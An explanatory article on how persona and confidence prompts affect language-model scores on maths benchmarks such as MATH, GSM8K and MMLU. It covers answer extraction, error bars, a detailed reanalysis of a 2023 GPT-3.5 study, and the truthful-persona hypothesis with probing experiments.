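# Persona and confidence prompts and language-model accuracy on maths benchmarks

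## What are persona and confidence prompts, and how is their effect on maths scores measured?

A persona prompt tells a language model who it is, for example "You are an expert in math". Confidence framing presents the model as sure or unsure of itself, or predicts its success or failure. People began using such prompts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended "Act as a" followed by a role. Users hope that a model addressed as an expert will answer like one. Maths is convenient for testing this because most test problems have a single right answer and a program can mark them.

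There are four possible reasons why a maths score differs when a line is added to the prompt. The line may change the kind of author the model imitates, how much reasoning the model writes before it answers, or the layout of the answer, which affects how often the marking program finds the answer. It is also possible that the line has no effect and the two scores differ by chance.

### From prompt to answer

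A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its developers have fitted these probabilities to a very large body of writing, which includes work by careful mathematicians and by people who get their sums wrong. The text so far therefore affects what the model writes next, and a persona prompt is part of that text.

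A model with only this training may continue a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, is one. The chat program combines the whole conversation into one long text, which often begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. A persona can go in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message.

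A reasoning model has had further training to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. This intermediate working is often hidden from the user. An instruction-tuned model from 2023 might write out its steps or skip them, depending on the request, and skipping them hurts accuracy because the steps hold intermediate results. A reasoning model works through the problem by default, so adding the same sentence to its prompt may have much less effect.

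### The kinds of instruction

An expert persona prompt describes the model as an expert in the question's field. Luz de Araujo and colleagues use "You are an expert in", followed by a subject, and vary how narrow the subject is, from mathematics to real analysis to the properties of the ceiling function.

A confident persona prompt describes the model as sure of itself rather than knowledgeable. In *Assessing the Impact of Prompting Methods on ChatGPT's Mathematical Capabilities*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 "You are a person with very high confidence in answering math questions", and in another condition replaced "high" with "low". Encouragement and doubt prompts give the user's opinion of the model, such as "I think you can do it!" or "I doubt you will be able to answer it". A no-explanation instruction asks for the answer without the working, and the same study worded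 it as "You are a person who gives no explanation to any of your steps".

One prompt often mixes several of these elements. The high-confidence prompt of Chen and colleagues combines a persona, a claim of confidence and the user's encouragement in one sentence. Their low-confidence prompt pairs an unsure persona with the user's doubt, and their no-explanation prompt is also a persona. As printed, the two confidence prompts also differ by a stray verb, since one has "respect to the following question" where the other has "respond to". If accuracy falls under the low-confidence prompt, the score alone cannot show whether the persona or the doubt caused the drop. Researchers would have to test each element separately to find out.

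Any extra sentence may also shift the score a little, whatever it is about. For this reason, Luz de Araujo and colleagues included personas irrelevant to the task, giving the model a name or a favourite colour. If an expert persona scores no higher than "Your favorite color is green", there is little evidence that the expertise itself helps.

### The benchmarks and where models stand on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school word problems written by people. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six.

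*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, graded in difficulty from 1 to 5. Several university students each attempted 20 of the problems. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the test set. Many later studies use MATH-500, which *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes as 500 test problems drawn at random from the full set.

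MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with four options per question. Chen and colleagues used its four mathematical parts: elementary, high-school and college mathematics, and abstract algebra. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with ten options. It has over 12,000 questions in 14 fields, according to the benchmark catalogue LLM Stats. Scores on the two tests should be read differently because blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU and 10% on a ten-option question.

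The remaining two are real contests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is for advanced high-school students, and 33 problems from its February 2026 round are suitable for automatic marking. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes both as part of MathArena, a platform that tests new models on recent mathematics.

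Leading models now solve nearly every problem in these contests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both, and MathArena retired them. In June 2026, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded 100% on AIME 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 99.17% for GPT-5.4, equivalent to one miss in 120 attempts. Less famous models also score highly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 97.7% for Beam and 99.2% for GLM 5.2. The older benchmarks are even easier. Hendrycks and colleagues placed AIME problems at level 5, the top of the MATH difficulty scale, so a model that does well on AIME has little room to improve on MATH. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that researchers had come to consider GSM8K solved and to blame the remaining errors on faulty answer keys, though some of those errors were real model failures.

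Errors in a benchmark's answer key put the highest achievable score somewhat below 100%. *KisMATH* (2025) describes a check of 1,000 GSM8K test problems that found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions. The wrong reference answers alone would lower a flawless solver's score by about one percentage point.

A model that scores 97% on AIME misses about one problem in 30, so even the best persona could add only 3 points, while a bad one could remove up to 97. An experiment with such a high baseline can detect harm but has almost no power to detect help, so a finding that the expert persona made no difference is almost certain in advance. To look for a benefit, researchers need a weaker model or harder problems. ArXivMath is a harder benchmark whose questions come from new research papers. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the leader on its October 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6.1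 Sol, scored 90.4%. On ArXivLean, which requires formal proofs that a computer can check, the best score is 47.2%, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

### One measurement, step by step

In one problem from the MATH benchmark, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different groups of two he can choose. The experimenter puts an instruction such as "You are an expert in counting and probability" before the problem and sends both to the model, which writes a response. A correct response ends with 7, because Tom can pick two yellows in one way and two different colours in six.

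Next, a program finds the final answer in the model's response, a step called answer extraction. Solutions in MATH mark the answer with a typesetting command that draws a box around it, so the program can compare the boxed answer with the reference, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. If the model leaves out the box, the program can score a correct answer as wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never used the box, however detailed the request, and they now send a follow-up message asking for the answer again in the right format.

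Graders differ a good deal here. Luz de Araujo and colleagues search the response for fixed text patterns. Chen and colleagues wrote a separate procedure for each benchmark:

- On MATH, their script looks for an exact match, then for an equal numerical value, and finally for the reference answer inside an equation anywhere in the response.
- On MMLU, ChatGPT itself rereads the response, with its history cleared, and names the letter chosen, in up to eight tries.
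- On GSM8K, ChatGPT receives the response together with the reference answer and judges whether they agree.

Samples checked by hand had error rates of 1.35%, 0.47% and 1.54% on the three benchmarks. These rates are low, but they are not broken down by prompt. If one prompt makes the model format its answers unusually, errors could be concentrated under that prompt without being visible in the benchmark's average.

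Response length can also affect scores. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) counts any response that reaches the model's length limit as incorrect, so a prompt that makes a model write longer responses could lower its score without changing how well it does the maths. *Limite 1B* (2026) tracks cut-off and malformed outputs separately, so readers can tell the two apart.

The experimenter repeats all this for every problem. Accuracy is the share of problems marked correct. The baseline is the same model's accuracy on the same problems, with the same grader, but without the added instruction. The effect of the prompt is the difference between the two in percentage points, so if the model scores 82% with the prompt and 74% without it, the effect is 8 points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that some had no persona-free control.

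### How much of a difference is chance?

Another set of problems of the same kind, or a second run in which the model happened to pick other words, would have given a somewhat different accuracy. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent problems, each simply right or wrong:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

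For the difference between two independent accuracies, the squares add:

SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

Suppose a model gets about 30% right on 500 problems. The standard error of that accuracy is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. For the difference between two such runs, it is √2 times as large, about 2.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so two runs with identical prompts could easily come out 5 points apart. If the prompts were different, a gap of that size could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

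The same sum for other test sets, again at 30% accuracy with one attempt per problem, gives a feel for which effects each could reveal:

| Test set | Problems | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, full test set | 5,000 | 0.9 points |
| MMLU-Pro, maths part | 1,351 | 1.8 points |
| GSM8K, test set | 1,319 | 1.8 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.9 points |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 33 | 11.3 points |
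| AIME 2026 | 30 | 11.8 points |

A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so evaluators let the model try each problem several times and average the results. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* uses eight attempts. Averaging removes only part of the noise. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of solving each problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Four attempts per problem then halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and more attempts can remove at most two thirds of it. The rest comes from which problems happen to be in the set.

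A persona experiment can reduce this noise because it tests the same problems under both prompts. Models tend to get hard problems wrong and easy ones right under either prompt, and subtracting the scores problem by problem before averaging cancels this shared variation. Miller calls this paired analysis. The formulas above ignore the pairing, so they usually overstate the noise.

In an invented example, the baseline run solves 150 of 500 problems and the persona run solves 165, a gain of 3 points. If the runs are treated as independent, the gain is about one standard error, too small to be evidence of an effect. Comparing the runs problem by problem can change that conclusion. If 20 problems went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the paired standard error is 1.0 point, and the gain is three times that. If 95 went from wrong to right and 80 from right to wrong, the paired standard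 error is 2.6 points, and the same gain is very weak evidence. A published table of averages would be identical in both cases, so readers need the results for each problem to distinguish them.

Such care is still uncommon. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, and another that pairing can make a test several times more powerful. Testing many prompts or tasks also raises the risk of false positives. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cover 27 tasks and call a difference significant at the 5% level, where one or two tasks would pass by chance even if the persona had no effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single joint test for comparing many conditions on the same questions, which reduces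 to Miller's paired test when there are only two conditions.

### Ability and score

A model's ability is what it can get right under some prompt or within some number of attempts, while its score is the share of problems it gets right under one particular prompt. The two can differ widely. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a little over 67% on a band of hard contest problems, and attributes the shortfall to a lack of reliability.

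## What happened when ChatGPT was told to be confident, to be unsure, or not to explain?

In December 2023 Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published a test of ten prompts on MATH, GSM8K and the mathematical parts of MMLU. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI shut that model down on 13 September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, so nobody can repeat the test on it. The model got fewer than a third of the MATH problems right, so a helpful prompt had more room to raise its score than it would with today's leading models.

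### The ten prompts

Each conversation began with the prompt, followed by the maths problem, and the researchers graded only the response to the problem. Four prompts were remarks about the task. One named its topic, one called the question difficult, one called it easy, and one read "You are an accurate calculator, please calculate the provided equation". Another three were short conversations in which the user sent two messages of small talk, or asked about maths or physics, before giving the problem.

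The other three were the personas quoted earlier. One is very confident and the user encourages it, one is very unsure and the user doubts it, and one explains nothing. Neither confidence prompt says the person is good at maths. Chen and colleagues hoped the confident version would make ChatGPT imitate someone who performs above average, and they cite Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis that models answer more truthfully when they adopt a credible persona. This would work only if confidence went with competence in the training text, and many people are confident but wrong.

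The researchers tried the no-explanation persona after ChatGPT confidently gave flawed reasoning in early trials, to see whether condensing the explanation would help. Their wording, "no explanation to any of your steps", could mean either leaving out the steps or leaving out only the reasons for them. The difference matters because GPT-3.5 can only do its working in the response.

### The scores

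The table gives the accuracy for each persona, with the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Baseline | High confidence | Low confidence | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 29.2% | 31.6% (+2.4) | 27.0% (−2.2) | 22.8% (−6.4) |
| GSM8K | 82.0% | 74.1% (−7.9) | 58.0% (−24.0) | 18.8% (−63.2) |
| MMLU maths | 79.5% | 62.0% (−17.5) | 74.1% (−5.4) | 20.8% (−58.7) |

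MATH was the only benchmark where the confident persona scored above the no-persona baseline and the unsure one scored below it, as expected if confidence helps. On GSM8K the confident persona beat the unsure one by 16 points, but both scored below the baseline. On MMLU the confident persona scored 12 points below the unsure one.

Some of the other prompts had effects just as large. The calculator prompt lowered the GSM8K score to 51.2%, perhaps because a word problem contains no equation to calculate, but hardly changed the MMLU score. The maths conversation, which opens with "What do you know about the Riemann?" and then asks whether maths is hard, raised MMLU to 91.3% but lowered GSM8K to 54.0%. Chen and colleagues remark that they might have recommended it if they had tested only MMLU. Small talk and questions about gravity also raised the MMLU score, by 3.3 and 5.3 points, so the mathematical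 content of the maths conversation probably did not cause its MMLU gain.

### Is the gain on MATH real?

The paper gives no standard errors and does not state how many MATH problems each prompt was tried on. Judging from the scores, the number was very likely 500. All eleven MATH accuracies (the baseline and the ten prompts) are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each of 500 problems were worth 0.2 percentage points. With a much larger set, about half of the accuracies should end in an odd digit, and the chance of all eleven ending in an even one would be about 1 in 2,000.

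On that assumption, ChatGPT solved 146 problems at baseline and 158 with the confident persona, a gain of 2.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs of that size is about 2.9 points, so the gain is about 0.8 of a standard error. If the persona had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about four times in ten.

A paired comparison might be more favourable to the persona, but it requires the results for each problem, which the paper does not include. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that, over many pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single score. By that rule of thumb, the standard error here is about 2.0 points, so the gain is about 1.2 standard errors. It could be more, because two runs of the same model may be more alike than runs of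 two different models. Even so, this is not enough evidence to conclude that the persona helped.

The confident persona was also the best of ten prompts on MATH, and the highest of ten scores is usually due partly to luck. If none of the prompts had any effect, the highest score would still be 2 to 3 points above the baseline on average, depending on how much noise cancels out because the prompts were tested on the same problems. The observed gain is within that range.

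The drops on the other benchmarks are too large to be chance, so something about the prompts or the grading lowered those scores. Even if each GSM8K score came from only 500 problems, the confident persona's loss of 7.9 points would be three standard errors. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a guide for people who run the benchmark, lists 100 questions each in abstract algebra and college mathematics, 378 in elementary mathematics and 270 in high-school mathematics, or 848 in all. If Chen and colleagues used them all, the confident persona's loss on MMLU is about eight standard errors, and it scored more than five standard errors below the unsure persona.

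### A score below guessing

Blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU, but with the no-explanation prompt ChatGPT got only 20.8%. For 848 questions, the standard error of random guessing is

√( 0.25 × 0.75 / 848 ) ≈ 1.5 points

so ChatGPT scored about 2.8 standard errors below chance. It got roughly 176 questions right, where a coin-flipper would average 212.

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to skipping step-by-step reasoning, which they say makes the model miss important parts of the work. That is surely part of the cause, but it can't fully explain the MMLU result. A model that guesses at random still gets 25%, and one that remembers anything useful about elementary arithmetic should do better. One possible reason for a lower score is that the wrong options in a maths exam often match common slips, so a hasty solver picks them more often than a guesser would. The grading may also have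 lowered the score.

On MMLU, ChatGPT itself extracts the chosen letter from its earlier response. According to the paper, the script gives it the response but not the question. One sample abstract-algebra question in EvalScope asks for the degree of a field extension and offers 0, 4, 2 and 6 as options A to D, with B correct. If ChatGPT, told not to explain, replied "4", it would be right, but a reader without the list of options could not tell which letter it meant. A response that yields no valid letter in eight tries presumably counts as wrong.

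If all the readable answers were blind guesses, the script would have to lose about 17% of the responses to bring accuracy down from 25% to 20.8%. If ChatGPT's answers were as accurate as at baseline, the script would have to lose 74%. The true share could be anywhere between these figures, or below both if tempting wrong options made ChatGPT do worse than guessing.

Results on the other benchmarks are consistent with the same suspicion. When told not to explain, ChatGPT kept 78% of its baseline score on MATH, where a script checks the answers, but only about a quarter on GSM8K and MMLU, where ChatGPT does the marking. It therefore scored higher on MATH's competition problems (22.8%) than on GSM8K's school word problems (18.8%), which would be strange if lost reasoning were the only cause of the drop.

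But one innocent explanation is that the MATH problems GPT-3.5 could solve in 2023 were probably the easy ones, some of which need only a step or two, while GSM8K problems need between two and eight. The GSM8K marking is also harder to fault, because ChatGPT is given the reference answer with the response, and a bare number should be easy to compare. Leaving out the working may well account for most of the drop on GSM8K, and grading problems may have added to the drop on MMLU.

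The MATH script has its own weakness, which could slightly inflate the score of any prompt that lets ChatGPT write at length. As a last resort, the script searches the whole response for an equation containing the reference answer. A long solution has many equations, so a small reference answer such as 2 may appear in one by accident. A bare answer is less likely to produce such a false match.

### What the manual check settles

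Chen and colleagues checked their graders by hand. The error rates given earlier come from 16 errors in 1,187 MATH responses, 131 in 8,500 GSM8K responses and 4 in 848 MMLU responses. They considered an average error rate below 2% good enough, but whether it is good enough for comparing prompts depends on which prompts the checked responses came from.

The paper describes the checked responses as "a random sample of responses from each method". Here "method" could mean each way of prompting or each way of grading. If it means prompting, and the MMLU sample was spread evenly over the baseline and the ten prompts, then about 77 of the checked responses came from the no-explanation prompt. Even if all four errors were among them, the error rate for that prompt would be about 5%, far short of the 17% needed above, which would largely rule out grading errors as the explanation.

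The sample sizes suggest that the researchers may have checked one complete run of each benchmark, since the four MMLU subjects have exactly 848 questions and GSM8K has about 8,500 problems. If that was the baseline run, we can't learn anything about terse responses from the check. The result also depends on what they counted as an error. If a human checker followed the same rule as the script, they might also have marked a response wrong for giving the right value without a letter, and the two would agree.

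Other work gives some idea of how well ChatGPT extracts answers from responses. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, used it to pick out the chosen letter from other models' responses. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 95% for a simple script with hand-written rules. Those responses came from 26 small models, many of which rambled or listed every option, so 66% is too low an estimate for ChatGPT's own tidier prose. Newer models do this much better. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports 98 to 99% accuracy for its extraction model, based on a check of 100 cases.

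A low average failure rate can still hide a very high one in a single condition. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the grading program failed to find an answer in 98% of the Korean responses from one small model, Gemma-3-4B-It, but in only 13% of its English ones. This was partly because the model followed the formatting instructions less well in Korean. A persona could also make a model follow formatting instructions less well in English.

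Some recent evaluations report how often a valid answer could be extracted from the model's response. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a separate model to extract the answer. That model is told not to solve the question and can return "no answer" or "multiple answers". The paper reports the share of responses with a valid answer alongside the accuracy. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that its program could not extract an option from 1.5% of 345,600 multiple-choice responses, with the share ranging from 0.9% to 2.3% across question languages. Chen and colleagues did not publish such a figure for each prompt, so it is unclear whether 20.8% reflects ChatGPT's maths or its formatting.

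### How far to trust the baseline

Das, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on the same benchmarks a few months later, as a baseline for *MATHSENSEI*, a system that gives a language model a calculator, a search engine and other tools. With step-by-step reasoning and no tools, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 34.5% on MATH and 77.0% on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues had reported 29.2% and 82.0%, about 5 points lower on MATH and 5 points higher on GSM8K.

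The gap on MMLU is larger. Das and colleagues report 84.6% for elementary mathematics, 57.7% for high-school mathematics, 49.0% for abstract algebra and 41.0% for college mathematics. The average, weighted by the number of questions, is 66.7%, almost 13 points below the 79.5% baseline of Chen and colleagues. The two teams used different prompts and graders, and may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Neither figure involves a persona, yet the gap between them is larger than any change in score produced by five of the ten prompts.

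The 91.3% score after the maths conversation looks even odder next to these figures. Even if ChatGPT had answered every elementary question correctly, it would have needed to get 84% of the remaining 470 right to reach that total, whereas the scores of Das and colleagues imply about 52%. The gain is about seven standard errors, so chance does not explain it. The conversation about Riemann may have greatly improved GPT-3.5's abstract algebra, but a quirk in the grading or in the choice of questions seems more likely.

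### What else differed between the conditions

No condition pairs a confident persona with a doubtful user or gives encouragement alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the user's expectation. The paper's February 2024 version has "respond to the following question" in all three persona prompts, so the apparent slip in the high-confidence prompt ("respect" for "respond") is not another difference between them.

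The "difficult" and "easy" prompts make a cleaner comparison because they differ in only one idea. Chen and colleagues included them partly to see whether "biasing the confidence level from the start" would affect the answers. ChatGPT scored 27.4% on MATH when told that the question was difficult and 29.0% when told that it was easy. On GSM8K the figures were 76.2% and 77.6%. On MMLU the "difficult" prompt did better, with 82.5% against 78.1%, a gap of 2.3 standard errors if all 848 questions were used. One such result in three comparisons is weak evidence. All three gaps are much smaller than the 16 points between the confident and unsure personas on GSM8K, or the 12 points in the other direction on MMLU. Something in the persona prompts seems to have mattered beyond the hint about how hard the question would be.

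Each condition also had only one wording. A different sentence about a confident person might have scored several points higher or lower, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from confidence and how much from that particular sentence. The paper does not report the length of the responses either. If the confident persona made ChatGPT answer more briefly on MMLU, its 62.0% could be a milder case of the effect of the no-explanation prompt.

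Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model, ten prompts and three datasets, and that other models might behave differently. They conclude that none of the ten prompts consistently improved on the baseline, that some raised accuracy on one dataset while lowering it on another, and that a prompting strategy that works in one domain does not necessarily work in another.

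## Why might a persona make a model more accurate?

Chen and colleagues' confident persona is based on the idea that a model learns to recognise who is writing. Its training text comes from people who disagree with one another, so it predicts the rest of a document better if it can tell from the beginning what kind of person wrote it.

### Inferring the author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) demonstrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is an unsigned list of ten statements by a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them.

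Most of the encyclopedia's authors are consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, and the model learned this distinction. Of the new articles it wrote, 31% fitted an author of the first type, 33% fitted the second, and the remaining 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. Andreas also trained a probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from the numbers inside a network (its activations). Using the activations partway through an article, the probe identified the author's type correctly 98% of the time.

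In ordinary prose, too, GPT-3 could produce a correct or incorrect belief depending on the character described. When the prompt said that a physicist called Pat was watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum, GPT-3 generated a continuation in which Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the continuation had Pat expecting the ball to land first, and included a statement that this was incorrect.

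Andreas cites an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. A prompt that said the answers came from a Professor Smith after careful deliberation raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions. The Professor Smith prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully, so the title of professor may explain only part of the increase.

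### The truthful-persona hypothesis

No author on the internet is right about everything. A health agency may be reliable on vaccines and never mention the climate, so imitating single authors wouldn't give a model any general notion of truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that reliable authors resemble one another, for example in their formal style or their agreement on certain facts, and that models learn to treat them as a group. They call this group a truthful persona. Their account of where training text comes from has two levels:

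θ_agent ~ p_agent( · | λ_persona )

x ~ p_text( · | θ_agent )

The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from", and the dot stands for the thing drawn. In the second line, *x* is a piece of text, and θ_agent describes the beliefs and writing style of the agent, or author, who produced it. p_text gives the probability of each text that this agent might write. In the first line, λ_persona describes a group of agents, and p_agent gives the probability that a member of the group has a particular set of beliefs and style.

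A model has only the text, so it must infer what kind of source wrote it. If a passage reads like the BBC, and the BBC shares features with other outlets that tend to be right, the model can continue truthfully even on a subject where its training data didn't include the BBC's view. The hypothesis is that models infer the persona from the context, represent it in their activations and write accordingly, which they can do only if truthful agents share recognisable features.

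A persona in this sense is a cluster of authors whose writing is in the training text. A persona prompt such as "You are an expert in math" is at best a clue to one of these clusters.

### Evidence from Alpaca

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model has inferred a persona before it starts to answer. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, and had an automatic judge label its answers truthful or untruthful. They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's activations on the question alone. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Here it is averaged over truthful and untruthful answers, weighted by the number of each.

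That is only a little better than guessing. If Alpaca answers truthfully 39% of the time, a classifier that always predicts "untruthful" gets an F1 of about 46% on this measure and an accuracy of 61%. The probes reached an accuracy of about 70%. They also did better than chance within five of the six largest question categories, so topic alone does not explain the result. But they may have detected something other than an author. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that the signal reflects the question's style or such assumptions.

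Their second test used fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further on new examples. They fine-tuned Alpaca on about 650 TruthfulQA questions, with either all true or all false answers, and tested it on 164 others. The test questions could not be answered from the facts in the training questions. As controls, they fine-tuned it on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers on the test questions and on a separate set of 83 questions about common misconceptions.

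| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The changes on TruthfulQA are far too large to be due to chance, and the controls show that practice at answering questions does not produce the gain. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths, as would be expected if fine-tuning switched the model to a persona it already had. Teaching it new facts should take more examples.

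But a model could also learn from few examples that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, a pattern Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. They still saw the gain when they withheld whole categories of question from training, but a habit of saying "no" would carry over to those categories too. The separate misconceptions test is a better check. On that test, training on the true answers added only 5.2 points, about 0.7 of a standard error, while training on the false answers removed 23.5 points, about three standard errors. So there is good evidence that a general persona can make Alpaca less truthful, but the evidence that one can make it more truthful comes mainly from a single benchmark, on which a model can raise its score by saying "no" more often.

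### Arithmetic with known authors

Researchers can't control who wrote the text on the internet, so Joshi and colleagues tested whether the clustering matters using synthetic arithmetic data in which they controlled every author. Each operator has a true reading and a false one. If the true reading of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, then op(3, 2) is 5 to a truthful agent and 1 to an untruthful one. Every equation in the training data begins with a symbol for the agent that produced it.

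Truthful agents use the true reading of an operator with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and untruthful ones with a probability between 0 and 0.2. In one version of the data, two agents are truthful on every operator and two on none, so there is a truthful cluster. In the other, each agent is truthful on a different set of operators. True equations still appear for every operator, but no agent is reliable in general. The researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch on each version.

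Probes were better at predicting whether the coming answer would be truthful when the data contained a truthful cluster. The researchers trained each probe on half the operators and tested it on the other half, so it could not succeed by memorising which agent was right about which operator.

A further experiment tested the model's answers on a fourth operator for agents it had seen using only the other three. When the training data contained a truthful cluster, the model answered truthfully for agents that had been truthful on the first three operators and untruthfully for those that had not. Without the cluster, it answered untruthfully even for the most truthful of these agents, because it followed the most similar agent in the training data, which used the false reading of the fourth operator.

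The researchers then looked at how the model arrives at its answer. One of the operators they used has a true reading that doubles the first number and keeps the first two digits, so 37 op 58 is 74. Its false reading takes the last digit of the sum of the two numbers, here 5, and adds it to the first two digits of the second number, which gives 63. At the equals sign, before the model had written anything, one probe tried to recover the true answer from the activations and another tried to recover the false one. (Strictly, each predicted the first digit where the two answers differ, here 7 or 6.)

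Across four agents, a probe for the true answer was right 92 to 100% of the time, and a probe for the false answer was right 79 to 96% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operator were right about 46% and 25% of the time. The model had apparently computed both answers for every agent, then selected the one that fitted that agent. If large models work in the same way, making one more truthful requires changing only how it selects between the answers.

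*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a loosely similar result for a language model solving word problems step by step. At each equals sign, the best probes predicted the number the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy, and similar probes could recover the correct result. But here the two numbers are identical whenever the model is right, so this is weaker evidence that the model holds two rival answers.

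### From truthfulness to maths

Suppose, to simplify, that a model imitates one of several kinds of author, *k*, with a probability that depends on the prompt. Its accuracy is then

P(correct | prompt) = Σ P(*k* | prompt) × P(correct | *k*)

where the sum runs over the kinds of author. In an invented example, a model gets 90% of problems right when it imitates careful writers and 50% when it imitates careless ones. If it imitates careful writers 70% of the time, it scores 78%. Now add a phrase to the prompt that is three times as common in the work of careful writers as in that of careless ones. By Bayes' rule the odds of a careful writer rise from 7:3 to 21:3, or 87.5%, and the score rises to 85%. No phrase could raise it above 90%, because that is how well the model does when it imitates its best authors.

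The same calculation can also give a lower score. If people who announce their confidence are twice as likely to be careless, the odds fall from 7:3 to 7:6 and the score drops to about 72%. GPT-3.5's mixed results with the confident persona therefore fit the theory, but almost any other results would too, unless someone first measures how confidence correlates with correctness in the text.

Applying the theory to maths also goes beyond what Joshi and colleagues claim. They restrict it to plausible falsehoods that appear in the training text, and exclude blatant errors and things a model makes up. The belief that vaccines are dangerous is shared by a group of people who write about it. Most wrong answers to a maths problem, such as that Tom can choose his two marbles in eight ways, are slips, and there may be no group of authors who share them.

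Maths problems are in this respect more like the TriviaQA control than like TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues chose TriviaQA because its questions have no popular false answers and so give a model little basis for inferring a truthful or an untruthful persona. Fine-tuning on correct trivia answers made Alpaca less truthful on TruthfulQA by 14.6 points, perhaps because it learned to give short, quick answers. Whatever the reason, learning to answer ordinary questions correctly did not move it towards the truthful persona.

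The researchers point out a related limitation of the toy arithmetic. They designed the true and false readings to be equally hard to compute, and the model could work out either in a single pass through the network. A competition problem may take many steps, and the correct answer isn't already in the activations to be selected. If a model performs each step correctly 98% of the time, it gets all ten steps of a ten-step solution right about 82% of the time, whoever it imitates. Andreas notes that a network does a fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so it has to spread a hard calculation over written steps.

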